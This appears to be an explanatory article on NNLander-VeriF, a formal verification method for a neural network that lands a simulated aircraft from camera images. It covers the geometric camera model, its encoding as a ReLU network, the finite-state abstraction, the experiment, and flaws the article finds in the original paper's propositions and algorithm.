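# NNLander-VeriF: verifying a neural network that lands an aircraft from camera images

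## The problem: proving a landing safe when the controller sees only images

NNLander-VeriF is a method for proving that a neural network landing an aircraft from camera images meets a stated requirement, such as never letting the aircraft run past the end of the runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), of the University of California, Irvine, described the method in a paper of the same name for the NASA Formal Methods symposium and tested it on a small network that brings a simulated aircraft down to a runway.

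This kind of proof is called formal verification. It is usually produced by a computer and covers every case a mathematical model allows, while testing covers only the cases someone ran. The difference matters for neural networks because their behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights that no engineer wrote, and good results on a million images do not prove what the network will do on the next one.

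### The closed loop

The aircraft's state ξ consists of four numbers: the pitch angle ξ_θ (nose up or down), the position across the runway ξ_x, the altitude ξ_y and the distance along the runway ξ_z. The runway is modelled as its left and right edges, two parallel line segments on flat ground that are 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart.

A camera turns the state into an image. Each pixel is either 0 or 1, with no greys, and the experiment uses images of 16 × 16 pixels. The controller, a trained neural network, takes the image and outputs a steering command u. It never receives the altitude or the pitch as a number. It is a ReLU network, which means that it consists of weighted sums and the function max(x, 0). A motion model f then takes the current state and the command and gives the state one time step later. Written as one formula, with C for the camera and NN for the controller:

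ξ(t+1) = f( ξ(t), NN( C( ξ(t) ) ) )

This repeating cycle is the closed loop. Errors can build up because a poor command moves the aircraft to a slightly wrong position, and the camera takes the next image from there.

In the experiment the motion model is simple. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second, always points down the runway, and the command is the rate at which the pitch changes. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the update is:

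ξ_z(t+1) = ξ_z(t) + 2.5 cos ξ_θ(t)

ξ_y(t+1) = ξ_y(t) + 2.5 sin ξ_θ(t)

ξ_θ(t+1) = ξ_θ(t) + 0.1 u(t)

There is no wind, and the aircraft never brakes.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of states. Two operators do most of the work. "Eventually", written ◇, means that a condition holds at some step of the flight. "Always", written □, means that it holds at every step. The paper gives one example of each:

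- φ₁ = ◇{ξ_θ = 0 ∧ ξ_y = 0}: at some point the altitude is zero while the pitch is also zero, so the aircraft has come down level.
- φ₂ = □{ξ_z ≤ 3000}: the aircraft is never beyond the end of the runway.

Both formulas are weaker than they look. φ₁ does not mention ξ_x or ξ_z, so a level touchdown in a field beside the runway satisfies it. φ₂ holds for an aircraft that hits the ground early. The update equations above also imply that a level aircraft covers 2.5 metres per step, and so uses up 3,000 metres in 1,200 steps, or two minutes (this calculation is not in the paper). Since this model aircraft cannot stop, φ₂ is only worth checking over a limited number of steps, and the paper allows time-bounded versions of its formulas.

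### Why a network verifier is not enough

Existing neural network verifiers take a box of inputs, meaning a range for each input number, and either prove that every input in the box gives an output in a stated set or find an exception. Santa Cruz and Shoukry call this component-level verification because it concerns the network alone. "The aircraft never enters this state" is a system-level claim about positions over time, which a network verifier does not model. The verifier might prove that all commands for a certain box of images lie between −0.1 and 0.1, but whether those commands are safe depends on where the aircraft is and how it moves.

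A box of pixel values that covers every real runway image also contains images that no runway could produce. Suppose a runway edge appears as a vertical line of 16 pixels in column 5 of the image, and from a slightly different position it appears in column 6. The smallest box containing both images must let all 32 pixels vary, so it contains 2³², or about four billion, black-and-white images (this is an illustration, not a figure from the paper). A handful show a straight edge, and the rest show dotted lines, scattered specks, two edges side by side or nothing at all. A controller can handle every real runway image correctly and still fail on some of these, so the verifier would report a failure that can never occur in flight. Shrinking the box to exclude them would also exclude real runway images.

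Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state, its sideways offset from the centre line and its heading error, and it is easy to specify a range for each. But the controller's input is a 128-pixel image, and specifying the right set of images would mean defining which ones look like a runway.

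The solution is to put a model of the camera in front of the controller. The combined function maps the aircraft's state to a command. Since the state is only a handful of numbers, it makes sense to ask whether the landing is safe for every state in a box. The proof applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the camera model is accurate.

### What can stand in for the camera

Researchers can do without a model if they give up on proof and search for failures instead. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft using a wing camera. Their toolkit, VerifAI, varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position in a flight simulator. The requirement combined both operators by specifying that the aircraft must come within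 1.5 metres of the centre line within 10 seconds and then always stay there. In about 4,000 simulated runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. It did badly in dim morning light, at a crossing with another runway, and on clear afternoons when the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture. Retraining on images from the same range of conditions cut runway departures to 0.6% in one version. This result is very useful, but no number of further runs could prove that the true rate is zero.

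*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) obtains a safety proof by leaving images out of the model. In the systems it studies, a perception network estimates the vehicle's position and a conventional program steers using that estimate. The paper replaces the camera and the perception network with an approximate abstraction, a function that takes the true state and returns a set of possible estimates. Linear regression on samples of the network's real output fixes the centre of each set. An optimiser then makes the set as large as possible without including any estimate that would lead the vehicle out of its safe range.

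The abstract system is therefore safe by construction, but it remains to be shown that the real network's estimates fall inside the sets. Hsieh and colleagues checked this on samples from two simulations, a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. Under some conditions over 90% of the estimates fell inside, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. They warn that this percentage is not the probability that the vehicle is safe. The percentage also depends heavily on the conditions sampled. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimates heading with 91.25% accuracy on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones.

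Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, went further and left perception out of the analysis entirely. They computed which sequences of estimates would keep a taxiing aircraft safe. They considered it infeasible to prove in advance that the network would produce only those sequences, so they proposed monitoring it for departures during operation. Neither approach fits NNLander-VeriF's controller very naturally, because that controller is a single network that maps pixels to a command, with no intermediate position estimate to abstract or monitor.

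Katz and colleagues kept images in the analysis but replaced the camera with a learned model. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The training data were 10,000 simulator images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, shrunk to 8 × 16 pixels. The generator takes the state plus two "latent" numbers, which account for image differences that the state doesn't determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Combining the generator with the controller gives a single network with four inputs. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that from any position on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

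The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This check is sensible, but it covers only a sample of images.

### Learned cameras since 2022

The learned option has improved considerably since Santa Cruz and Shoukry wrote their paper. Much recent work uses world models, which are networks that learn to produce the observations a system would receive in a given situation.

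*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent numbers, so that each state gives exactly one image. Latents have no physical meaning, and a verifier that must allow for their whole range considers far more images than the camera would produce. The benchmarks are a braking car in the driving simulator CARLA and three standard control exercises, including balancing a pole on a cart. For each set of starting states, the method computes bounds on everything the simulated loop can do over 20 steps, then certifies that the property is satisfied or violated, or returns no verdict. Within a fixed computing budget, it left 8% of the starting set undecided for the pole and 56% for the car.

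Geng and colleagues measure fidelity in three ways: the pixel error, the difference between the controller's actions on generated and camera images, and how far the resulting closed-loop trajectories drift apart. Low pixel error alone does not ensure that the controller behaves the same way on both kinds of image. In one exercise, a version of the model trained only to match images had a slightly lower pixel error than the final version, but its trajectories drifted by about 3% of the state range, compared with 0.07% for the final version.

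The current version of the paper limits these certificates to the loop with the learned camera and leaves any transfer to the real image-based system for future work. The research group's announcement of the first version, Safe Autonomous Systems' *New preprint*, reported that guarantees had carried over to the real system, but the narrower statement is the one to rely on. The "real" camera in these comparisons is also part of a simulator.

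*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) instead keeps the variation but ties it to physical quantities. In its colour model of emergency braking, the single latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof over the latent's range covers an identifiable range of lighting. On the taxiing images of Katz and colleagues, the paper's smallest model outperformed the GAN with about a fifth as many parameters, but the new proofs are only for the braking task. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier used a GAN for that task and left 38% of the cells undecided. In the table, structural similarity measures how well a generated image preserves the layout of the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

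| Learned camera | Structural similarity | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | 0.449 | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | 0.449 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | 0.823 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The only complete result is for the less faithful camera model. The colour run was unfinished, and nearly all of its undecided cells had not yet been analysed. It also used a simpler perception network than the original benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with held-out simulator frames but acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that a model matches the camera it replaces.

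### The case for geometry

That admission is central to Santa Cruz and Shoukry's argument. They objected that the abstractions in the work of Katz, Hsieh and their colleagues are "only tested on a set of samples". A proof about the closed loop then depends on a component that nobody has proved anything about. The objection was fair in 2022, and it applies equally to the world models.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry instead model the camera with a geometric formula. For an ideal pinhole camera of known focal length and a runway of known size, the formula gives the position of each runway edge in the image from the aircraft's state. It needs no training data and holds for every state, including unsampled ones. Engineers once designed vision systems around such formulas but largely gave them up because learned systems performed better. Santa Cruz and Shoukry propose to still use learning to design the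 controller, but to use the camera formula in the proof by rewriting it as a second neural network with hand-set weights, called the perception network.

An obvious objection is that this works only for scenes simple enough to describe mathematically. Katz and colleagues had already written that an exact mapping from state to image "often does not exist in complicated, real-world scenarios". The TaxiNet failures involved shadows, dim light and a crossing runway. A picture made of two lines contains none of these, so a geometric proof would not have covered them. The geometric model is also exact only for an ideal camera. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report no comparison with photographs from a real aircraft, so in that respect their model is no better supported than the work they criticise.

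A geometric camera model also simplifies reality, but its assumptions are explicit: two straight edges, black-and-white pixels, no noise and a perfect lens. An engineer can judge each of them against a given airport and camera, whereas the corresponding assumptions of a GAN are implicit in its weights. How useful this is depends on the scene, and a runway is especially suitable because it is flat, straight and of known dimensions. Geng and colleagues, who use learned models, acknowledge that geometric bounds work well in structured settings such as runway landing but struggle elsewhere. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) later try to loosen this restriction in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, keeping an explicit map from states to images but allowing for uncertainty in what the camera records.

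## Building the camera model as a neural network

The perception network has to turn a few numbers describing the aircraft into 256 pixel values using only weighted sums and max(x, 0). The camera formula does not have that form, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry split it into a change of coordinates, which handles the operations that a ReLU network cannot perform exactly, and a network that computes the rest.

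### Pinhole projection

A pinhole camera is an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point, with no lens to blur or bend the image. An object twice as far away looks half as big, so the formula divides by distance. Suppose a point on the runway lies X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. In a 16 × 16 image its position is:

column = 8 + k X / Z

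row = 8 − k Y / Z

The centre of the image is (8, 8), rows are numbered from the bottom up, and k is the focal length in pixels. The camera rounds both coordinates down and sets the resulting pixel to 1.

The paper uses a focal length of 400 mm but gives no sensor width, so the worked examples in this section, calculated from the paper's formulas, assume a square sensor 40 mm wide. Each pixel is then 2.5 mm wide, and k is 160.

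A ReLU network cannot divide by Z exactly. Its output is continuous and piecewise linear, so its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces joined without gaps. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, a 2016 paper, shows that a ReLU network can represent any function of this kind. But the graph of 1/Z is curved everywhere, so no finite number of flat pieces can match it.

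Flat pieces can closely approximate the camera's projection. A runway edge 20 metres to the left appears 3.2 pixels left of centre from 1,000 metres away and 1.6 pixels left from 2,000 metres. A straight line between these values gives 2.4 pixels at 1,500 metres, but the correct figure is 2.13. More pieces would shrink the error, and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) notes that even one hidden layer can approximate a continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range. But a proof built on an approximation has to account for the error at every later step, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry wanted to avoid that.

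### The change of coordinates

Their solution is to describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway edge would appear in the image, before rounding. The left edge starts at sideways position L_x and forward position L_z, and has length r. With k and the image centre filled in as above, the paper's formula is:

ζ₁ = 8 + k (L_x + ξ_x) / (L_z cos ξ_θ + ξ_z)

ζ₂ = 8 − k (L_z sin ξ_θ + ξ_y) / (L_z cos ξ_θ + ξ_z)

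ζ₃ = 8 + k (L_x + ξ_x) / ((L_z + r) cos ξ_θ + ξ_z)

ζ₄ = 8 − k ((L_z + r) sin ξ_θ + ξ_y) / ((L_z + r) cos ξ_θ + ξ_z)

ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃

The near end of the edge appears at (ζ₁, ζ₂) and the far end at (ζ₃, ζ₄). The fifth number is included because the network will need this combination of products, and a ReLU network cannot multiply two inputs exactly either. The five numbers are the image coordinates ζ, and the function h computes them from the state.

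For example, suppose a level aircraft is on the centreline, 40 metres up and 1,000 metres short of the runway. The runway's left edge has L_x = −20, L_z = 0 and r = 3,000, so its ends are 1,000 and 4,000 metres ahead. The near end appears at (4.8, 1.6) and the far end at (7.2, 6.4). The fifth coordinate is 4.8 × 6.4 − 1.6 × 7.2 = 19.2.

The model still includes the division and the sines, but they are now in h, outside the network. The verifier only needs a range for each image coordinate. Predicting the aircraft's next position still requires h and its inverse, which the method evaluates separately at the centre of each region.

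The published formula also does not quite match the motion model. In the formula, ξ_z is the remaining distance to the start of the runway, which should shrink during the approach, but the printed motion equations make it grow. Changing a sign would fix this.

Pitch is a more serious problem. When L_z is 0, as in the experiment, ξ_θ drops out of ζ₁ and ζ₂, so the near end of the runway stays at the same point in the image however far the nose tilts. With a real camera fixed to the aircraft, a tilt of 0.01 radians would move the whole runway by about 1.6 pixels. In the formula, it moves only the far end, by 1.2 pixels. This is because the formula uses ξ_y and ξ_z as coordinates along the tilted camera's axes, while the motion equations use them as altitude and distance along the ground. The two definitions agree only at zero pitch. Rotating the two coordinates before projecting would correct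 this, but the paper's equations omit that step.

The formula also applies only before the aircraft reaches the runway. It divides by zero at ξ_z = 0, and beyond that point it places the near end above the horizon, although that end is now behind the camera. A model that covered touchdown further along the runway would have to cut off the part of the edge that the camera has passed.

### Drawing the line

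The network now has to work out which pixels lie on the line between the two end points. It does this by checking whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four edges. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a pixel edge from A to B, a standard algorithm computes four numbers:

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

O₂ = ζ₃(A_y − B_y) + ζ₄(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

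O₃ = −ζ₁A_y + ζ₂A_x + ζ₃A_y − ζ₄A_x + ζ₅

O₄ = −ζ₁B_y + ζ₂B_x + ζ₃B_y − ζ₄B_x + ζ₅

The signs of O₁ and O₂ show which side of the pixel edge each end of the runway line is on. The signs of O₃ and O₄ show which side of the runway line A and B are on. The corners of a pixel are fixed, so all four numbers are weighted sums of the image coordinates, and the corner positions determine the network's first weights. Without ζ₅, O₃ and O₄ would contain products.

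In the example, the pixel edge from (5, 3) to (6, 3) has O₁ = −1.4, O₂ = 3.4, O₃ = 2.4 and O₄ = −2.4. The values in each pair have opposite signs, so the runway line crosses this edge, at (5.5, 3).

Comparing signs takes only absolute values, and a ReLU network can compute those exactly because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The quantity

|a| + |b| − |a + b|

is zero when a and b have the same sign. When the signs differ, it is twice the smaller of |a| and |b|. In the example it is 2.8 for the first pair and 4.8 for the second. An edge counts as crossed only if both results are positive, which is the same as their minimum being positive. The minimum is also within reach of a ReLU network:

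min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The 2022 paper gives the sign test with the opposite sign and does not specify how to combine the two results for one edge. The version used here comes from an appendix to *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023). This version computes ζ₅ as a separate first step, takes the minimum for each pixel edge, and merges the four edges of a pixel in a final ReLU layer.

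The camera model uses 68 × q × q ReLU neurons per runway line for an image of q × q pixels. The paper does not break this figure down, but 17 neurons for each of a pixel's four edges would account for it: 12 for the two sign tests, four for the minimum and one in the final layer. At q = 16, the model has 17,408 neurons for one line and 34,816 for both, compared with 256 in the experiment's controller.

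Feeding the perception network's output into the controller gives the augmented network, which maps image coordinates directly to a steering command. Both parts are ReLU networks, so the combination is one too. The main benefit is that an existing verifier can check the combined network over five inputs instead of 256 pixels. As long as those inputs describe a real runway edge, the verifier doesn't check images of scattered specks or dotted lines.

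### Whether the images are exact

The perception network that Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe does not match the pinhole camera, although they write that it "will produce the same images" and that this is straightforward to show.

The camera sets a pixel to 1 when the runway line passes through it, but in the example the network's score for the crossed edge is 2.8. Rescaling the score would not fix this, because it varies with the positions of the line and the edge. No ReLU network of any size could match the camera exactly, because a ReLU network's output is continuous and a camera pixel jumps from 0 to 1 as the aircraft moves smoothly. A strict 0/1 image needs a threshold. The 2022 paper and the 2023 appendix both describe the pixels as 0 or 1, but neither includes a threshold.

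The network can also miss the runway altogether. If the aircraft in the example is moved back to 8,000 metres, the left edge runs from (7.6, 7.2) to about (7.71, 7.42), entirely inside one pixel. It crosses no pixel edge, so the network leaves the image blank, whereas the camera would set that pixel to 1.

Another failure occurs much closer to the runway. When the aircraft is level on the centreline at an altitude of 20 metres, each runway edge is as far to the side of the camera as it is below it, so the edge appears as an exact diagonal that passes from pixel to pixel through the corners. At each corner, O₃ or O₄ is zero, so the sign test gives zero and the network detects no crossing anywhere. Both runway edges disappear, whatever sensor width is assumed. Textbook versions of the algorithm, such as the one in lecture slides by Bruda (2023), avoid this by checking separately whether an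 end of one segment lies on the other.

An aircraft will rarely be at exactly 20 metres, but the network is continuous, so the runway also fades near that altitude. At 20.5 metres and a distance of 1,000 metres, the pixel edge from (5, 5) to (6, 5) scores 0.36, whereas the camera's image would be at full strength.

Most of these problems look fixable. An extra test could detect a line that starts and ends inside one pixel. Two ReLU neurons could form a steep ramp that turns every score above 0.1 into exactly 1, correcting both 2.8 and 0.36. Scores between 0 and 0.1 would still give grey pixels, and the proof would need a separate argument for the states that produce them.

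In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) add an explicit threshold. Their model draws filled polygons by testing whether each pixel's reference point lies inside. The last layer outputs 1 if two sums are equal and 0 otherwise. This gives true black-and-white images, but the layer is no longer continuous, and they call the model "neural-network-like". A polygon small enough to fit between reference points still doesn't appear in the image. Their proofs also assume that the image changes at a limited rate as the camera moves, which cannot be true when a pixel switches between black and white.

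The proof in NNLander-VeriF covers a controller that receives the perception network's images. Those images show roughly the right lines in most positions, with varying brightness. A controller that receives strict 0/1 images from a camera could respond differently, and the paper does not bound the difference.

### Whether image coordinates determine the state

Working in image coordinates is valid only if they preserve all the information in the state. Proposition 1 states that h is bijective, meaning that each state corresponds to exactly one set of image coordinates and vice versa. Proposition 2 follows from this and states that the closed loop satisfies a requirement in the original coordinates exactly when it satisfies it in image coordinates. The paper omits the proof of Proposition 1 for brevity.

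A proof is possible for most states. Take a runway that starts at the origin, as in the experiment. The sideways offsets of the two end points from the image centre are ζ₁ − 8 and ζ₃ − 8, and their ratio s is the distance to the far end divided by the distance to the near end. This gives

r cos ξ_θ = (s − 1) ξ_z

The two heights in the image give a similar expression for the sine:

r sin ξ_θ = (s(8 − ζ₄) − (8 − ζ₂)) ξ_z / k

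The runway length r is known, and r² = (r cos ξ_θ)² + (r sin ξ_θ)², so the only unknown left is ξ_z. Solving for it then gives the altitude, sideways position and pitch. In the example, s is −3.2 / −0.8 = 4 and the sine term is zero. That leaves 3,000 = 3 ξ_z, which gives the correct distance of 1,000 metres.

This fails when the aircraft is directly in line with the runway edge, because both sideways offsets are zero and their ratio is undefined. For example, a level aircraft at 40 metres altitude and 1,000 metres distance has the same image coordinates as one pitched by 0.001 radians at about 36 metres altitude and 900 metres distance. Proposition 1 is therefore false as stated, and so is Proposition 2 for any requirement that separates two such states. The experiment keeps the aircraft pointing straight down the runway, so the problem does not arise on the centreline, where the aircraft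 is never in line with either edge.

Using both runway edges would remove the ambiguity, because the aircraft cannot be in line with both. When the aircraft is on the centreline, the right edge mirrors the left one, so its end points are (16 − ζ₁, ζ₂) and (16 − ζ₃, ζ₄) and its product term is 16(ζ₄ − ζ₂) − ζ₅. These are all weighted sums, so the network can compute them without new inputs. If the sideways position can vary, the relation between the two edges involves a product again, and the network needs two columns and a product term as three extra inputs.

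Santa Cruz and colleagues also point out that positions differing by a small fraction of a pixel produce identical finished images, so no camera of this kind can be strictly one-to-one. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which concerns the coordinates before rounding, but the controller receives only the pixels.

The other half of the bijection claim also needs a restriction, because the state has four numbers and ζ has five, so most combinations of five numbers correspond to no state. If ζ₅ in the example rises from 19.2 to 25 while the other four stay fixed, O₃ and O₄ become 8.2 and 3.4, and the network no longer detects the crossing at (5.5, 3). No aircraft position produces that input, but a verifier that lets all five numbers vary independently will include it and may report a failure that cannot happen in flight. The extra inputs cannot hide a real failure, so the check remains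 sound but is stricter than necessary.

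## Dividing the flight into regions and checking each one

A network verifier can check the augmented network's commands at a single time step, but a landing takes hundreds. To link the time steps, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the image coordinates into regions and build a graph of the moves the aircraft could make between them.

### From regions to a graph

Every region is a box of the same size, with a centre cᵢ and half-width ε. The graph, known as a finite-state abstraction, has one node for each region. An arrow from region i to region j means an aircraft in i could be in j one time step later. The graph has to include every possible move because a missing arrow could leave a possible crash undetected, although extra arrows make the proof harder.

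To find the arrows from region i, the method first computes where the region's centre, cᵢ, goes. The inverse of h converts cᵢ into an aircraft state, the augmented network gives the command, the motion model gives the next state, and h converts that state into a single point in image coordinates.

An aircraft elsewhere in the region will end up somewhere else, partly because it starts from a different position and partly because the controller may give it a different command. The method therefore widens the point in every direction by

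δ_ζ = β(ε, τ) + γ(μ, τ)

where τ is the length of a time step. The first term, β, limits the effect of the different starting position, and γ limits the effect of the different command. The command deviation bound μ is the most that any command in the region may differ from the command at its centre. Region i gets an arrow to every region that the widened box touches.

This works only if suitable functions β and γ exist. Santa Cruz and Shoukry assume that they do, using a condition from Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions*. A system is incrementally forward complete, or δ-FC, if the following holds for any two starting states and any two command sequences:

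distance between the flights at time t ≤ β(distance between the starting states, t) + γ(largest difference between the commands, t)

Both functions are zero when the difference is zero and grow continuously with it. The aircraft need not be stable, since two flights that start close together may drift apart, but the distance between them cannot jump. Zamani and colleagues illustrate this with a small vehicle for which β = (1 + 1.267t)r, where r is the initial distance. Over their time step of 0.3 seconds, the distance grows by at most 38%.

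Proposition 3 in the 2022 paper states that if every path through the graph satisfies the requirement, so does every flight of the closed loop. It relies on a theorem by Zamani and colleagues, who note that the theorem also holds for any other box guaranteed to contain all possible next states. A tighter calculation could therefore replace β + γ without changing the rest of the method.

### Working backwards from the commands

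Drawing the arrows requires a value for μ, which could be found by computing how much the commands vary within each region. Santa Cruz and Shoukry note that this computation is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Existing tools give upper limits instead, but these are so loose that the graph would contain many moves that no aircraft could make.

NNLander-VeriF starts with a small μ, builds the graph, and runs a model checker, a program that searches the graph for a path that violates the requirement. If the checker finds none, NNLander-VeriF increases μ and tries again. A larger μ can only add arrows, so if the graph fails at one value, it fails at every larger value. The last value that passes is the amount of variation the landing can tolerate.

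A network verifier can then check whether any command in each region differs from the command at that region's centre by more than this μ, without finding the exact maximum difference.

The experiment uses PeregriNN, a verifier developed in the same department (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, *PEREGRiNN*, 2020). A ReLU neuron is either on and passes on its weighted sum, or off and outputs zero. Once every neuron's setting is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of settings. PeregriNN fixes a few neurons and lets the others take a wider range of values than they could in the real network. If this looser network has no violation, neither does the real one with those neurons fixed, so PeregriNN can skip all combinations of the remaining neurons' settings. Otherwise it fixes another neuron, the one whose value in the looser network is furthest from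 what a real ReLU would output.

Khedr and colleagues tested PeregriNN on 300 problems involving networks of 512 to 1,536 neurons. It settled 206 of them within 300 seconds each, while the best of four competing tools settled 172. The augmented network is far larger, with about 35,000 neurons if it draws both runway edges. But it has only five inputs, compared with 784 for the test networks, and within a small region many of the perception network's neurons probably cannot switch between active and inactive.

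### Sound but not complete

Proposition 4 states, without a written proof, that the method is sound but not complete. It is sound because the graph contains every move the aircraft can make, provided no command deviates by more than μ. Every flight then follows some path through the graph, so if all those paths are safe, every flight is safe.

The method is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove that a landing is safe when it is. Some paths in the graph correspond to no flight. An arrow into a region might depend on the aircraft arriving at one corner, while the next arrow depends on it leaving from the opposite corner. The widened boxes also include positions that no aircraft would reach. And the algorithm uses a single μ everywhere, so one region where the controller reacts sharply can block the proof even if no flight goes there. The paper's overview instead gives each region its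 own bound, which would help.

### Errors in the printed algorithm

The paper's Algorithm 1 does not quite implement this procedure. Its loop increases μ after every check, including the one that fails. Suppose the graph passes at 0.8 and fails at 0.9, and the next value on the list is 1.1. The loop then stops with μ at 1.1, so the verifier would accept commands that deviate by up to 1.1, although the graph is only known to be safe up to 0.8.

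The text is also ambiguous about μ_max. It describes the aim as finding the largest spread compatible with the requirement, but then calls the value at which the graph "no longer satisfies" the requirement μ_max. The algorithm also has an upper limit for μ, and if the graph still satisfies the requirement beyond that limit, the loop repeats the same check forever.

The second half of the algorithm goes through the regions and sets the overall verdict to "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. Each verdict overwrites the one before, so the algorithm returns only the verdict for the last region. With 4,096 regions, it could return "safe" even if the first 4,095 failed.

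The intended rule is easy to reconstruct:

1. Increase μ while the graph satisfies the requirement, and keep the last value that passed. If even the smallest value fails, stop without a proof.
2. Use the verifier to check every region against that value.
3. Return "safe" only if every region passes. Otherwise return "not proved".

These may be mistakes only in the printed version, and the program that Santa Cruz and Shoukry ran may have been correct.

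### The experiment

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on a controller with two layers of 128 neurons each. They used imitation learning, training the controller to copy example flights from various starting points.

The requirement tested is that the aircraft never enters one unsafe state, at a distance of 800 metres, an altitude of 200 metres and a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). NNLander-VeriF also gives two example requirements, landing level and staying short of the runway's end, but does not test either. Landing level would be difficult to prove with regions of this kind, because it requires an altitude of exactly zero and a region also contains other altitudes.

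The grid covers values from 0 to 16 for ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃, with ε = 1, giving 16³ = 4,096 regions. The model checker searched 20 steps ahead. Santa Cruz and Shoukry built graphs for μ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, and the time to build and check one rose from 2,000 seconds at the smallest value to 7,000 at the largest. They report μ_max = 1.1, but the ambiguity above makes it unclear whether the graph passed at that value. If it failed, the verifier should have used 0.9.

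PeregriNN took an average of 76 seconds per region, and the paper concludes that the network is safe and satisfies the requirement. Proving this requires checking all 4,096 regions. The paper shows timings for 100 random regions and for regions 1 to 500, but does not say that PeregriNN checked them all. Doing so would feasibly take about 3.6 days on one machine (this calculation is not in the paper). If PeregriNN checked only the 100 random regions and all of them passed, about 3% of the grid, or 120 regions, could still plausibly fail.

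### What the numbers imply

The calculations in the rest of this section use the paper's formulas but do not appear in it.

Twenty steps last 2 seconds, during which the aircraft flies 50 metres. The paper illustrates a landing with camera views numbered 1, 300 and 1,000. If those are time steps, the landing takes about 100 seconds and the check covers 2% of it. The result would extend to the whole flight if the aircraft always ended the 20 steps inside the set of starting states, because the same proof would apply again. The paper does not specify the starting set for the experiment.

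The value of μ also looks very generous. The command is a pitch rate in radians per second, so μ = 1.1 allows the command anywhere in a region to differ from the command at its centre by up to 63 degrees per second.

NNLander-VeriF calls ε a radius, which makes the half-width 1, but 16³ separate cubes in a 16-pixel grid would have a half-width of 0.5. In their 2023 paper, Santa Cruz and Shoukry also call a similar parameter a radius but add and subtract only half of it.

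| Half-width of region | β | γ at μ = 0.1 | γ at μ = 1.1 | Total at μ = 0.1 | Total at μ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 pixels | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.3 |

A spread of 8 pixels in each direction is very large for a 16-pixel grid. On the 40 mm sensor assumed in the earlier examples, a level aircraft 1,000 metres from the runway and 40 metres up moves by less than 0.02 pixels in one step. The arrows therefore depend almost entirely on the widening rather than on where the aircraft is going.

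It is therefore hard to see how the graph could have passed. For an aircraft on the centreline, the near end of the left edge always appears in the lower left quarter of the image, so the useful part of the grid is only 8 pixels across in those two coordinates. Even with the smallest widening in the table, a path of a few arrows could cross that part of the grid. If the unsafe state lay in one of these regions, the model checker should have found a path to it well within 20 steps for every μ tested.

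One possible explanation is that the unsafe state is not in the grid. At a distance of 800 metres and an altitude of 200, the formula gives ζ₂ = 8 − k/4, where k is the focal length in pixels. On a 40 mm sensor this is −32, far below the bottom of the image. The grid would include the state only if the sensor were at least 200 mm high. If the state was outside the grid, the graph contained nothing to avoid and would pass automatically. Alternatively, the program may have calculated the widening differently from the printed formulas. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right without the sensor size.

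The check must also handle arrows that leave the grid. Zamani and colleagues discard any command that might take the system outside its permitted range, which they can do because they are designing the controller. When the controller is already fixed, the graph needs an extra "outside" node, and a sound check has to treat that node as potentially unsafe. The 2022 paper does not mention such a node.

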